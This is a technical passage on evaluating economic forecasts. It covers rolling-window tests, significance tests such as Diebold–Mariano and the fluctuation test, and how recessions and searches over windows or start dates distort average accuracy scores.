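The case for adapting the window in recessions rests mainly on 1990, because the lead over the best fixed window is only 0.002 in the other two recessions. The 1990 column covers June to October, which only partly matches the NBER recession, from the July 1990 peak to the March 1991 trough. The data begin in September 1987, so in those months the 32-month rule and the all-history rule used almost the same data. The all-history rule included only one to five extra months, from between September 1987 and January 1988, yet one rule had an R² of 0.009 and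 the other −0.031.

Capponi and colleagues attribute the advantage of short look-backs in 1990 to the oil shock that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which made earlier data a poor guide. But the extra months in the longer of the two fixed look-backs include the stock market crash of October 1987. A few days of extreme returns can dominate a sum of squared errors, so much of the gap between the fixed rules may come from whether the crash was still in the look-back. ATOMS could also have gained from dropping the crash.

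In 2007–09 the 32-month rule was the worst of the fixed windows and the all-history rule was the best. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a long look-back reduces noise in volatile data and may include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one more closely than the preceding months do. By 2008 the full history included the recessions of 1990 and 2001, while the 32 months before the crisis began contained no recession.

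## What the average error estimates

A score pooled over a whole test period is the average loss of one method, including its window length and refitting schedule, over one set of past dates. It averages over reversals like the one between short and long look-backs in the recessions of 1990 and 2007–09. Forecasters usually want to know the method's expected future loss instead. The past average is a good guide to that if future conditions resemble the mix in the test period, and if the period provides enough evidence to limit the effect of chance.

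### The model or the method

Suppose a monthly series equals a constant μ plus noise with variance σ². A benchmark always forecasts zero, and a rival forecasts the mean of the last R months. If the forecaster knew μ, the rival's expected squared error would be lower than the benchmark's by μ². But the forecaster has to estimate μ, which adds σ²/R to the error, so the rival's real advantage is

μ² − σ²/R

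With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, knowing the mean would lower the expected squared error by 0.010. Estimating it from a 60-month window adds 0.017, so the rival forecasts worse than the benchmark even though its model is correct. With a 200-month window, estimation adds only 0.005, and the rival forecasts better. The two are equally accurate at 100 months.

Econometricians disagree about which of these comparisons matters. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, showed how to test hypotheses about accuracy at a model's true parameter values, which the estimates would approach with unlimited data. By that standard the rival is better, whatever its window. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, compare forecasts with the estimation error left in, so the answer depends on R. In a working version of the paper, Giacomini and White (2003) call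 what they evaluate the "forecasting method", which includes the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of window. In their example of a correct model with many coefficients and a simpler, wrong one, West's test will tend to choose the large model, while theirs may choose the small one. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, call the two ideas population-level and finite-sample accuracy.

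The RMSFE from a rolling test measures finite-sample accuracy, because every forecast uses estimated coefficients. A researcher who wants to measure population-level accuracy has to adjust it. When one model is a special case of the other, a common adjustment by Clark and West adds the average squared gap between the two forecasts to the larger model's advantage. In the example with a 60-month window, the rival's raw advantage is −0.007, the squared gap averages 0.027 and the adjusted advantage is 0.020. A paper can therefore report that a predictor significantly improves on a benchmark even though the forecasts that used it had the higher MSFE. The adjusted result is useful to an economist who wants to know whether unemployment contains any information about future inflation, but not to a central bank choosing between two forecasts.

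Holding data back reduces a test's power, which Diebold has criticised. This loss matters most for questions about population-level accuracy, and Giacomini and White make a similar point in the working version of their paper. The case for a rolling test is stronger when the researcher wants to evaluate the method as a forecaster would use it.

### Can two methods be equally accurate at every date?

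Giacomini and White also changed the null hypothesis, the assumption that a test tries to reject. In theirs, nobody can predict at any forecast origin which of the two methods will be more accurate. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, showed how rarely that can be true. If the forecasts are f and g and the outcome is y, the difference in squared errors is

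(y − f)² − (y − g)² = (g − f)(2y − f − g)

At the origin, f and g are known numbers. If they differ, the expected value of this expression is zero only if the expected outcome is (f + g)/2. For it to be zero at every date when the forecasts differ, the expected outcome would always have to equal their midpoint, which is affected by any estimation errors they contain.

McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, illustrates the problem with monthly inflation forecasts from Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan. Under the null hypothesis, expected inflation each month equals the average of the two banks' forecasts. If the null also holds for Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs must always make identical forecasts.

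A researcher learns little from failing to reject the null hypothesis. The hypothesis is almost certainly false, which would matter less if the test reliably rejected it, but the test often does not. McCracken built an artificial series for which the null hypothesis holds at one window length, then ran the test at other lengths, where it is false. The test generally rejected in well under 25% of samples unless there were 1,000 forecasts, and sometimes in only 10% even then.

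The criticism does not apply to the weaker hypothesis that two methods are equally accurate on average over time, which Zhu and Timmermann say is more common in practice. A separate problem is the distribution of the test statistic. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the statistic grows without limit even though the null hypothesis is true. An earlier draft, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2019), attributes this to estimating the coefficients on one fixed window. A rolling test re-estimates them, so the counterexample does not apply to it. Giacomini and White's theory does not cover expanding windows, because it requires a window of limited length.

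### The average as a mixture of regimes

"Equally accurate on average" depends on which dates go into the average. If the test period contains several regimes, the pooled score is

MSFE = Σ (share of the test period in regime r) × (MSFE within regime r)

Suppose model A has an MSFE of 1.0 in expansions and 4.0 in recessions, and model B has 0.9 and 9.0. If recessions fill a share w of the test period, the pooled scores are

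MSFE of A = 1.0 + 3.0w

MSFE of B = 0.9 + 8.1w

B wins only if 5.1w is less than 0.1, that is, if recessions fill less than about 2% of the months. B gains 0.1 in each month of expansion and loses 5 in each month of recession, so one recession month cancels 50 months of expansion. Recessions have filled about 7% of the months in the US since late 1982, but their share is far smaller in many test periods.

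| Test period | Months | Recession months | MSFE of A | MSFE of B | RMSFE of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 – February 2020 | 128 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| July 2009 – October 2026 | 208 | 2 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| January 1985 – December 2019 | 420 | 34 | 1.24 | 1.56 | 1.12 |
| January 2000 – December 2009 | 120 | 26 | 1.65 | 2.66 | 1.27 |

Every row compares the same models over different dates. A researcher who tested them on the long expansion after 2009 would choose B. Extending the test to October 2026 adds a recession, but the researcher would still choose B because that recession lasted only two months.

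Recessions count for more in a relative score than their share of the months. The ratio of two MSFEs is the average of the ratios within each regime, weighted by the regime's share of the benchmark's total squared error. From 1985 to 2019, recessions filled 8% of the months but accounted for 26% of A's squared error. The MSFE ratio is therefore 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 2.25 = 1.25, and its square root is the 1.12 in the table.

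A forecaster can also replace the historical shares with expected ones. Someone who thinks the economy will be in recession for a quarter of the next two years should expect an MSFE of 1.75 from A and 2.93 from B. This works only if each model's MSFE within a regime stays the same from one episode to the next.

Using B in expansions and A in recessions would be better still. A researcher can use Giacomini and White's conditional approach to test whether something known at the forecast origin predicts which model will do better. The official recession dates would not help, because the NBER committee announces them too late.

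### Is the difference larger than chance?

The MSFEs of A and B within each regime were given, but a researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of errors, so some gaps between scores are due to chance. Hewamalage and colleagues point out, for example, that if a series is a pure random walk, no method can truly improve on the forecast of no change, and any method that scores better does so by luck.

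The usual check is a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. The researcher

1. computes the loss difference at each scored date, d(t) = e₁(t)² − e₂(t)², where e₁ and e₂ are the two methods' errors;
2. averages the P differences to get d̄;
3. estimates their long-run variance, ω² = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + …), where γ₀ is the variance of d, γⱼ is the covariance between differences j periods apart, and the weights wⱼ usually shrink to zero as j grows;
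4. divides the average by its standard error, DM = d̄/√(ω²/P);
5. rejects equal average accuracy at the 5% level if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In the ten-quarter example, the rolling window's squared errors exceed the expanding window's by an average of 0.77. The variance of the six differences is 2.45, so if we ignore correlation among them, the standard error is √(2.45/6) = 0.64 and the statistic is 1.2. Chance could easily produce a difference this large, and six forecasts are far too few for the 1.96 threshold to be accurate.

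The third step matters because the targets of long-horizon forecasts overlap, so a surprise in June affects the errors of both the January and the February forecast of growth over the next 12 months. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, note that even the errors from an optimal forecast h steps ahead can be correlated up to h − 1 periods apart.

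If monthly surprises are independent and normally distributed, the squared errors of two 12-month forecasts made j months apart have a correlation of (1 − j/12)² for j up to 12. Summing these correlations over all j gives the MSFE a variance about eight times what it would be with independent errors, so 300 monthly forecasts provide only about as much information as 37 independent ones.

Long-run variances are also hard to estimate. A common rule sets the number of lags in step 3 to 4(P/100)^(2/9), rounded down, plus one. With 300 forecasts, the rule gives six lags, which in this example would capture a little over half of the true variance and make the standard error about a quarter too small. But using more lags adds noise, because each one brings in another estimated covariance. In McCracken's simulations, the rule worked at least as well as setting the number of lags equal to the horizon.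 At a 12-step horizon, however, the test still rejected a true null hypothesis slightly too often, even with 1,000 forecasts.

Inoue and Rossi use a correction for multi-step forecasts by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which multiplies the statistic by

√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P)/P]

For 12-month forecasts this factor is 0.96 with 300 forecasts and 0.81 with 60, so it matters most in short test periods.

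### Hundreds of months, three recessions

Overlapping targets cause correlation, and so do unbroken runs of recession months. Suppose the monthly loss difference between A and B varies randomly around its regime average with a standard deviation of 0.5. From 1985 to 2019, A's average advantage is 0.31. A researcher who treated the 420 months as independent would get a standard error of 0.07 and a test statistic of 4.3, which would look like very strong evidence for A.

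The 34 recession months, however, come from only three recessions, which lasted 8, 8 and 18 months. Allowing for correlation up to 11 months apart, with weights that fall steadily to zero, raises the standard error to 0.19 and lowers the statistic to 1.7, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

In the 128 months of expansion from July 2009, B's advantage is only 0.10, but its standard error is 0.04 and the statistic is 2.3. The researcher would therefore conclude that B is significantly better in those months, but find no significant difference over the 35 years in which A's MSFE was a fifth lower. The first result is correct for the 128 months, but it is not evidence about a period that includes recessions, because none of the 128 differences came from one.

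More months of expansion would make the estimate of B's small advantage more precise, but only more recessions would improve the estimate of its large disadvantage, and recessions are rare. If they started at random at the 1985–2019 rate of three in 35 years, no recession would start in about 42% of ten-year test periods. Even among 35-year periods, about 5% would have no recession starts and about 8% would have six or more.

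### Searching over windows and start dates

The threshold of 1.96 assumes that the researcher fixed the window length and the test period before seeing any results. In a rolling test, choosing the window length often also sets the test period, because the first forecast can't be made until the first window is full.

Suppose the data run from January 1990 to December 2007 and the horizon is one month. With a ten-year window, the first scored month is January 2000, and the 96 scored months include the eight months of the 2001 recession. With a twelve-year window, scoring starts in January 2002, and none of the scored months is in a recession. Even if window length had no effect on the errors of A and B, A would have the lower MSFE with the ten-year window (1.25 against 1.58), and B would have the lower MSFE with the twelve-year window (0.90 against 1.00). To compare window lengths fairly, a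 researcher has to score all of them on the same dates.

Inoue and Rossi list published studies with windows from 42 to 216 observations, many of them on exchange rates, and say that researchers commonly report results for only one window length. Readers cannot tell how many others the researchers tried.

Inoue and Rossi simulated series of 200 observations in which the null hypothesis was true, and tested it at the 5% level. A researcher who tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and reported the best result would have wrongly rejected the null in 17.5% to 25.3% of samples, depending on the type of test. Trying only a few well-spaced windows raised the rate above 13%. Longer samples do not solve the problem, since the excess persists in their calculations for unlimited data.

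Inoue and Rossi correct for the search over window sizes by including it in the test. The researcher computes the Diebold–Mariano statistic for every window size between 15% and 85% of the sample, takes the largest absolute value and compares it with 2.75 instead of 1.96. Another version compares the average of the absolute values with 1.74. Both thresholds are for models that are not special cases of each other, and Inoue and Rossi give separate thresholds for models that are.

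Giacomini and White compare accuracy in finite samples, where it can depend on the window length. In the constant-mean example, the two methods are equally accurate only at R = 100, so a large statistic at another length correctly indicates a difference. For short, fixed windows, Inoue and Rossi therefore use the smallest absolute value of the statistic across window lengths, and reject equal accuracy only if the difference is significant at every length.

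A corrected search over window sizes can also find predictability that a single window misses. Inoue and Rossi tested two models of monthly exchange rates against a forecast of no change. One model uses interest-rate differences, and the other uses the rules that central banks follow in setting rates. With the 120-month window used in earlier work, the tests rejected the no-change benchmark at the 5% level for only two currencies per model. The corrected tests gave much stronger evidence for the models, mostly at shorter windows. However, these are population-level tests, so a rejection means that the predictors contain information about exchange rates, not that the models' forecasts had a lower RMSFE than the forecast of no change.

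Hansen and Timmermann studied the same problem for the start of the test period in expanding-window tests. They found a false-success rate of 15% with one useless extra predictor and nearly 22% with five. At the 10% level, the rates are 25% and 38%.

Their correction uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the larger model if its extra predictors are worthless. The researcher computes one for every start date between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample and keeps the smallest. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level.

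Hansen and Timmermann applied this to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. One model used the default spread, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, to forecast returns. Its p-value was consistently below 5–10% if the test period started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but with earlier or later starts the model showed no significant advantage over the historical average. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which rises to more than 10% after the correction. A second model, based on dividend yields, had a smallest p-value below 0.1% and remained significant after the correction.

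They also tested whether four common factors, extracted from 131 economic series, improve on an autoregression in forecasting monthly US inflation. The p-value was close to 1 for the earliest start dates, in the mid-1970s, but below 10% for many start dates after 1980, with a low of about 2%. A researcher who happened to start the test in the 1980s could have reported a success, but the result is not significant at the 5% level after the correction.

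Starting the test period early makes false successes rarer and usually brings in more recessions. But it makes the first training windows short, so a model with many coefficients will make larger early errors than it would with today's data.

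## How stability is read from errors over time

If a model makes large errors early in the test period and small ones later, its average RMSFE does not describe its accuracy in any particular year. Researchers therefore also check how steady a method's accuracy has been, usually by comparing its scores across parts of the test period.

### Stable forecasts and stable accuracy

"Stability" has two meanings in forecasting. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) studies the stability of the forecasts themselves, meaning how little a method's forecast for a date changes as that date gets closer. The Philadelphia panel's forecasts for growth in the third quarter of 2026 were very stable in this sense, with medians of 2.3%, 2.2% and 2.5% in three successive surveys. All three were at least 1.8 points below BEA's second estimate of 4.3%.

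Stable forecasts are useful when changing a plan is expensive, as it is for a firm that has already ordered supplies. Ma and colleagues trained a model on hourly data to avoid both errors and revisions. Compared with the same model fitted in the standard way, its forecasts for a given hour varied 15.8% less, and its MSFE was 3.9% higher one hour ahead but about 6% lower 9 to 12 hours ahead. Ma and colleagues also cite a study of weather forecasts in which the size of revisions was only weakly related to the size of errors.

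In a rolling test, stability usually means that the errors stay about the same size over time. A forecast can stay constant while the size of its errors changes, as in Rossi's example of a forecast that always equals a country's average growth. Suppose growth is 2% for four quarters, 4% for three, −4% for one and 2% for another four. The average is 2%, so the forecast is always 2%. The errors average zero, so a test for bias finds nothing wrong, but the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is 0 in the first year, 12 in the second and 0 in the third.

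### The spread of scores across folds

Forecasters usually summarise stability by reporting the mean and standard deviation of the MSFE across folds. Many readers take a small standard deviation to mean that the method is reliable and a large one to mean that it is not, but to draw either conclusion they need to know how much the MSFE would vary across folds by chance.

Suppose a model is perfectly stable and its errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². The MSFE of a fold with n errors then has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of σ²√(2/n).

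| Errors per fold | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 141% | 71% | 50% | 41% | 22% |

With quarterly data and one-year folds, chance alone gives fold MSFEs a standard deviation of 71% of their mean. Among ten such folds, the lowest MSFE is typically about a fifth of the true value and the highest about 2.2 times it. A researcher could easily look for an economic explanation for a tenfold difference between years that is due only to chance. Fold RMSFEs vary less, with a standard deviation of about 36% of their mean, because taking the square root shrinks large values.

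Economic forecast errors usually vary more than this. If their distribution has kurtosis κ (a measure of how common extreme values are, equal to 3 for a normal distribution), the share becomes √((κ − 1)/n). With κ = 6 and four errors per fold, it is 112%. Overlapping targets also raise the share. If a researcher forecasts growth over the next four quarters and makes a new forecast every quarter, it rises from 71% to about 103% with normal errors.

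A large spread in scores across folds is weak evidence that accuracy has changed, and a small spread is weak evidence that it will stay the same. One reason is that the folds share most of their training data. With a rolling window of 80 quarters and a step of four, neighbouring windows have 76 quarters in common, and even the first and tenth share 44. The estimated coefficients therefore change little from fold to fold, and their errors tend to raise or lower the scores of neighbouring folds together. In a model with 20 coefficients, estimation error adds about a quarter to the mean squared forecast error. Much of that error does not appear in the spread, although it could be quite different if the researcher had fitted the model to another 80 quarters.

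The other reason is that the folds may all come from one regime. In the earlier example, model A has an MSFE of 1.0 in expansions and 4.0 in recessions, and model B has 0.9 and 9.0. Model B would have an expected MSFE of 0.9 in each of ten annual folds from the 2009–2020 expansion, and the spread across those folds would be close to the chance level of 41%. Their standard deviation would not reflect the model's MSFE of 9.0 in recessions.

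The spread can also change for reasons unrelated to the method, such as the fall in the volatility of US growth in the mid-1980s. Dividing each fold's score by a benchmark's score on the same dates removes much of this effect, but the ratio of two averages of four errors is also very noisy. Keeping all the individual errors and tracking how the difference between the model's and the benchmark's errors changes over time is better.

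### Plotting the difference in squared errors

A simple way to do this is to plot a running total of the difference in squared errors. If e₀ is the benchmark's error and e₁ the model's,

D(t) = Σ (e₀(s)² − e₁(s)²), summed over all scored dates s up to t

The line rises when the model is more accurate than the benchmark and falls when it is less accurate. A reader can compare the two over any period by checking whether the line ends higher than it starts, so the researcher's choice of start date matters much less than it does for a single average.

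The table shows the expected value of D for model A, with model B as the benchmark.

| Period | Months | Change in D | D at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1985 – July 1990 | 67 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| August 1990 – March 1991 (recession) | 8 | +40.0 | 33.3 |
| April 1991 – March 2001 | 120 | −12.0 | 21.3 |
| April – November 2001 (recession) | 8 | +40.0 | 61.3 |
| December 2001 – December 2007 | 73 | −7.3 | 54.0 |
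| January 2008 – June 2009 (recession) | 18 | +90.0 | 144.0 |
| July 2009 – December 2019 | 126 | −12.6 | 131.4 |

The plot shows that A's average advantage of 0.31 a month came entirely from 34 months, and that A lost a little in each of the other 386.

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, made this kind of plot well known in finance. The equity premium is the return on shares minus the return on safe short-term debt. Economists had proposed many variables to predict it, including dividend yields, interest rates and inflation, and had tested them with different methods and periods. Welch and Goyal tested them all in the same way, on data that ran to 2005 and in some cases began in 1872. For each variable they fitted

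premium(t) = γ₀ + γ₁·x(t − 1) + error

on the data available at each date and compared the forecast with the average premium up to then.

Most of the models had predicted poorly for 30 years. When a variable had once looked statistically significant, the evidence often came from the years up to the oil shock of 1973–75, and especially from the shock itself. Critics had objected that a real relation could fail out-of-sample tests because those tests have low power. Welch and Goyal answered that if too little data were the only problem, the models should do worst early in the sample, when the training windows are short, but they did worst late in the sample.

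The results have held up fairly well. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) added 29 variables from 26 later papers and extended the data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out of sample, leaving fewer than ten.

The plot can make luck look like a trend, because a running total of independent random numbers can climb or fall for years. In the example, if monthly differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, chance alone would typically move the line by about 5.6 over the 126 months after June 2009, while Model B's real advantage moves it by 12.6. A reader would find it hard to tell a real advantage half that size from luck.

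### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, turned the idea of looking at accuracy over time into a formal test. Unlike the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two methods' average accuracy, their fluctuation test asks whether the methods are equally accurate at every point in the test period. The researcher

1. computes the difference in squared errors, ΔL(j), at each of the P scored dates;
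2. adds up the differences in a window of m dates centred on date t, and moves the window through the test period;
3. divides each sum by its standard error, which gives F(t) = ΣΔL(j)/(σ̂√m), where σ̂² is the long-run variance of the differences;
4. rejects equal accuracy if the largest absolute value of F(t) exceeds a threshold that depends on m/P.

The threshold must be higher than the usual 1.96 because the researcher checks many windows. At the 5% level, it is about 3.4 when m is a tenth of the test period and about 3.2 when m is a fifth. A plot of F(t) with these boundaries also shows when one method was better.

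In a simulated example from Giacomini and Rossi, an autoregression and a small structural model of the economy describe the data about equally well over the full sample. The autoregression is better at the start and the structural model is better at the end, so the average hides the change. On real data, they found that a well-known structural model of the European economy improved during the 1990s relative to vector autoregressions, which forecast several series from their joint past.

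Rossi applied the fluctuation test to forecasts of the equity premium, using annual data and 20-year rolling windows. She found no evidence that any of six predictors beat the historical average at any time. Five of the six beat a random-walk benchmark, but only sporadically. The default spread on corporate bonds, for example, did well mainly in the 1950s. She also tested monthly forecasts of the pound–dollar exchange rate based on the difference between the two countries' interest rates. Over the whole test period, their MSFE was 0.0249, against 0.0245 for a forecast of no change, and the difference was not significant in ordinary tests. The fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate forecasts beat the no-change forecast in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

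Economists call these periods "pockets of predictability". Rossi cites Allan Timmermann's explanation that when investors adopt a successful forecasting method, their trading removes the pattern it relied on. She also notes that some pockets may be due to chance. Researchers who try many predictors will find some that happen to work in one decade and fail in the next, which looks just like a real relation that has disappeared. The fluctuation test's threshold allows for the search over dates but not for a search over predictors.

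The same approach works for a single forecaster. If a forecast uses its information well, nobody should be able to predict its errors from the forecast itself. In the regression

error = α + β·forecast + u

both α and β should be zero. Rossi tested this for forecasts of US inflation two quarters ahead. Over the whole sample she could not reject it for either the Federal Reserve (p = 0.81) or the Philadelphia panel (p = 0.80). But their underestimates of the 1970s had cancelled their later overestimates. When she repeated the test in rolling windows and compared the largest statistic with a suitably higher threshold, she rejected it for both.

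The fluctuation test can easily miss a change, however. In the example of models A and B from 1985 to 2019, the long-run standard deviation of the monthly differences is about 3.85, mostly because of the three recessions. With a window of 84 months, a fifth of the test period, the expected F(t) peaks at 2.4, in windows that contain the whole 2007–09 recession. The threshold is 3.2, so the test would usually miss the change, because the window mixes the recession with too many months of expansion. With a window of 42 months, the expected F(t) peaks at 3.5 and the threshold is 3.4, so the test would reject slightly more often than not.

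The test would also miss model B's advantage in expansions. In an 84-month window without a recession, F(t) is about −0.2, because recessions elsewhere in the record inflate the standard error. Rossi describes a version that computes the standard error within each window, but this would only bring F(t) to about −1.8. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* warns more generally that changes in volatility can distort such tests, and uses resampling to correct the thresholds.

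Giacomini and Rossi admit that the fluctuation test is not the most powerful test for any particular kind of change. *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (2010) pairs it with a one-time reversal test, which suits a single large switch. For each possible date, the researcher tests whether the average difference is zero both before and after it, then takes the largest statistic. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) instead proposes applying standard structural-break tests to the differences, including one that allows for several breaks.

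### Breaks in the parameters and changes in accuracy

Rossi uses a few simple examples to support her claim that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. Suppose

y(t) = β·x(t − 1) + ε(t)

where x and ε are independent and average zero, and the forecaster always predicts zero. The expected squared error is β² times the variance of x, plus the variance of ε.

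| | β | Variance of x | Variance of ε | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| β changes and the noise falls | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| β stays at 1 and x becomes more volatile | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Between the first and second rows, x becomes a useful predictor but the accuracy of the zero forecast stays the same, so a break in the parameters does not always change accuracy. Between the second and third rows, the expected squared error doubles although the coefficient stays the same, so accuracy can also change without a break.

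The same is true when comparing two methods. Suppose that β is always 0.5 and ε has a variance of 1, and compare a forecaster who knows the true model with one who uses the mean of the last 40 observations. If x has a variance of 1, the true model's expected squared error is lower by 0.28. If the variance of x falls to 0.2 and stays there, the gap shrinks to 0.08, because x now varies too little to help much, even though β has not changed. This plausibly happened when short-term interest rates were held near zero for years. A researcher could easily mistake the smaller gap for a breakdown in the relation.

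Parameters can also change while the relative accuracy of two methods stays the same. Suppose one method forecasts the mean of the last 50 quarters, the other always forecasts zero, and the noise has a variance of 1. If the true mean averaged 0.2 over the window but has now fallen to 0.15, the rolling mean's outdated data and estimation noise add 0.05² + 1/50 = 0.0225 to its expected squared error. The zero forecast adds 0.15², which is also 0.0225. The two would stay equal at every date only if the true mean followed a very particular path, which would be a remarkable coincidence in real data.

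Once a researcher has found a change in accuracy, break tests are still useful for explaining it, because a forecaster would respond differently to a shift in a coefficient than to a rise in the target's volatility.

### Forecast-breakdown tests

The fluctuation test needs two methods or a condition that good forecasts should meet. A forecast-breakdown test needs only one model, because it compares the model's errors on new data with its errors on the data used to fit it. Giacomini and Rossi proposed such a test in 2009. At each origin, the researcher computes the surprise loss,

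SL(t+h) = e(t+h|t)² − average squared error on the training window

and then the statistic

√P × (average surprise loss)/Ω̂^½

where Ω̂ is an estimate of the long-run variance of the losses. A large positive value means that the model forecast worse than its fit led the researcher to expect.

Overfitting produces positive surprise losses even in a stable economy. In the earlier example of a correctly specified regression with five coefficients and 40 observations, the average surprise loss is 0.25σ². Giacomini and Rossi therefore provide a correction to subtract from the average surprise loss. Surprise losses also rise when the target becomes more volatile, so a breakdown is not necessarily a reason to abandon the model.

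Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, found that the test often misses large changes. They point out that it is equivalent to testing whether the average loss changed on the date that divides the training data from the first forecasts, so it loses power if the change came at another time. They propose instead to find, for each possible division of the sample, the date at which the average loss on the later data changed most, and then take the largest result over all divisions.

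They compared the tests on simulated series of 150 observations. In one set of simulations, the mean switches between −δ and +δ every 50 observations, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The forecasting model includes the previous value of the series as a predictor. With a fixed window, the researcher fits the model only once, on the first observations. The table shows how often each test detected a change at the 5% level.

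| Test | δ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise loss, fixed window of 40 | 13% | 53% | 98% | 38% | 2% | 0% |
| Surprise loss, fixed window of 100 | 5% | 6% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Double search, fixed window | 9% | 45% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Double search, rolling window | 8% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The surprise-loss test with a window of 40 almost never detects the largest changes, though a reasonable test should detect large changes more often than small ones. One reason is that large shifts inflate the estimated variance of the losses, which is in the denominator of the test statistic. Another is that, in any model with a lagged value, a large shift in the mean of the training data makes least squares push the coefficient on the last value towards 1, so the model forecasts roughly the last value. It then makes one huge error at each shift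 and recovers in the next period, so the shift looks like a single outlier in the losses. This is also why the double search fails with a rolling window.

Perron and Yamamoto found the same pattern in real data when they forecast monthly US inflation from past inflation and unemployment, using data from 1959 to 2018. With a fixed window and a split in 1979 or 1984, the surprise-loss statistics were all below 1 in their simplest specification, far from significant. The double search gave values of 34 to 87, above the 1% threshold of about 16. With a rolling window, it gave only 8 to 12, below the 5% threshold of about 13.

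They therefore recommend a fixed window for detecting changes, while agreeing that rolling or expanding windows usually forecast better when the economy is unstable. The advice makes sense for testing whether the economy has changed in a way that affects the model. But a forecaster who will refit the model every quarter needs to know how the method performs with refitting, and its quick recovery after a shift is an advantage. For that forecaster, the rolling test's failure to detect a change is partly correct, but it hides the large errors at the moment of the shift, which a plot of the squared errors would show.

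### Regimes that are not in the record

All these methods find changes by comparing one part of the record with another, so they are weakest for the most recent data. With a centred window of 84 months, the last value of the fluctuation statistic refers to a date 42 months before the end of the sample. If one forecasting method started to fail six months ago, those months make up only 7% of the last window. Giacomini and Rossi's 2007 paper includes a sequential test for monitoring two models as new data arrive, but it too can detect a change only after the errors have happened.

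None of the methods can detect a change that has not happened yet. Perron and Yamamoto write that a model with a record of stable forecasts "can more safely be applied in real time". This is true as long as the future resembles some part of the record. Tests that condition on the state of the economy have the same limit, because they need past examples of each state.

A forecaster choosing between models A and B in February 2020, with a test period that began in July 2009, would see model B's fold scores vary no more than chance predicts. The plot of squared-error differences would show B gaining on A at a steady rate, and the fluctuation test would find no reversal. A breakdown test could suggest that B had improved, because the training windows for the early forecasts included the large errors of the 2007–09 recession. But for March 2020, the first month of the next recession, B's expected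 squared error was 9.0, ten times its average over the previous decade.

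## Whether a record from calm years holds in recessions and shocks

Model B is an invented example, built to fail in recessions. Real models also make larger errors when a recession begins. But in tests of real models, many complex ones that do no better than a simple benchmark in calm years do much better than it in recessions. A record from calm years can therefore make a method look safer or less useful than it is.

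### US output growth in expansions and recessions

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, forecast US GDP growth for 1992–2011 one and two quarters ahead, using only the data available at each forecast origin. They scored the forecasts over the whole period and separately for recessions and expansions. Their widely differing models included a structural model derived from assumptions about how households and firms behave, several vector autoregressions, and a factor model that switches between an expansion state and a recession state. The benchmark was an autoregression with two past values, or AR(2).

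The models made larger errors in recessions than in expansions. In expansions the AR(2) was about as accurate as the complex models, and sometimes more accurate, so most of their advantage came in recessions.

The pattern also appears in models that use monthly data. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (2019) re-examined a Bayesian model that combines quarterly GDP with monthly indicators. Over 1985–2011, the model's RMSFE was up to 22% lower than the AR(2)'s. The two were about equally accurate in expansions. In recessions the model's RMSFE was almost 60% lower at best, and the quarters of 2007–09 contributed most.

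The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes weekly nowcasts, which are forecasts of growth in the current quarter or one just before or after it. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) compares 21 weekly nowcasts for each quarter from early 2002 to mid-2020 with simple benchmarks. In expansions, the nowcasts were at best about as accurate as the average of past growth. In recessions, their MSFE was about 90% lower than the benchmark's, so their RMSFE was roughly a third as large.

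Monthly data can improve a forecast much more in a recession than in an ordinary quarter, mostly because the error is squared. Suppose average growth is 3% and the monthly data point to 2.5%. If the data are right, using them instead of the average lowers the expected squared error by 0.5², or 0.25. If they point to −5%, using them lowers it by 64, as much as in 256 ordinary quarters. As new data arrived, the nowcasts for the third quarter of 2009, just after the recession, rose from −1.76% on 29 May to 5.1% by 30 October, while a forecast of average growth hardly changes from one quarter to the next.

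The New York Fed began publishing its nowcasts in 2016. Its staff reconstructed the 2002–2015 nowcasts afterwards, so the large accuracy gain in 2007–09 comes from a model whose designers knew about that recession.

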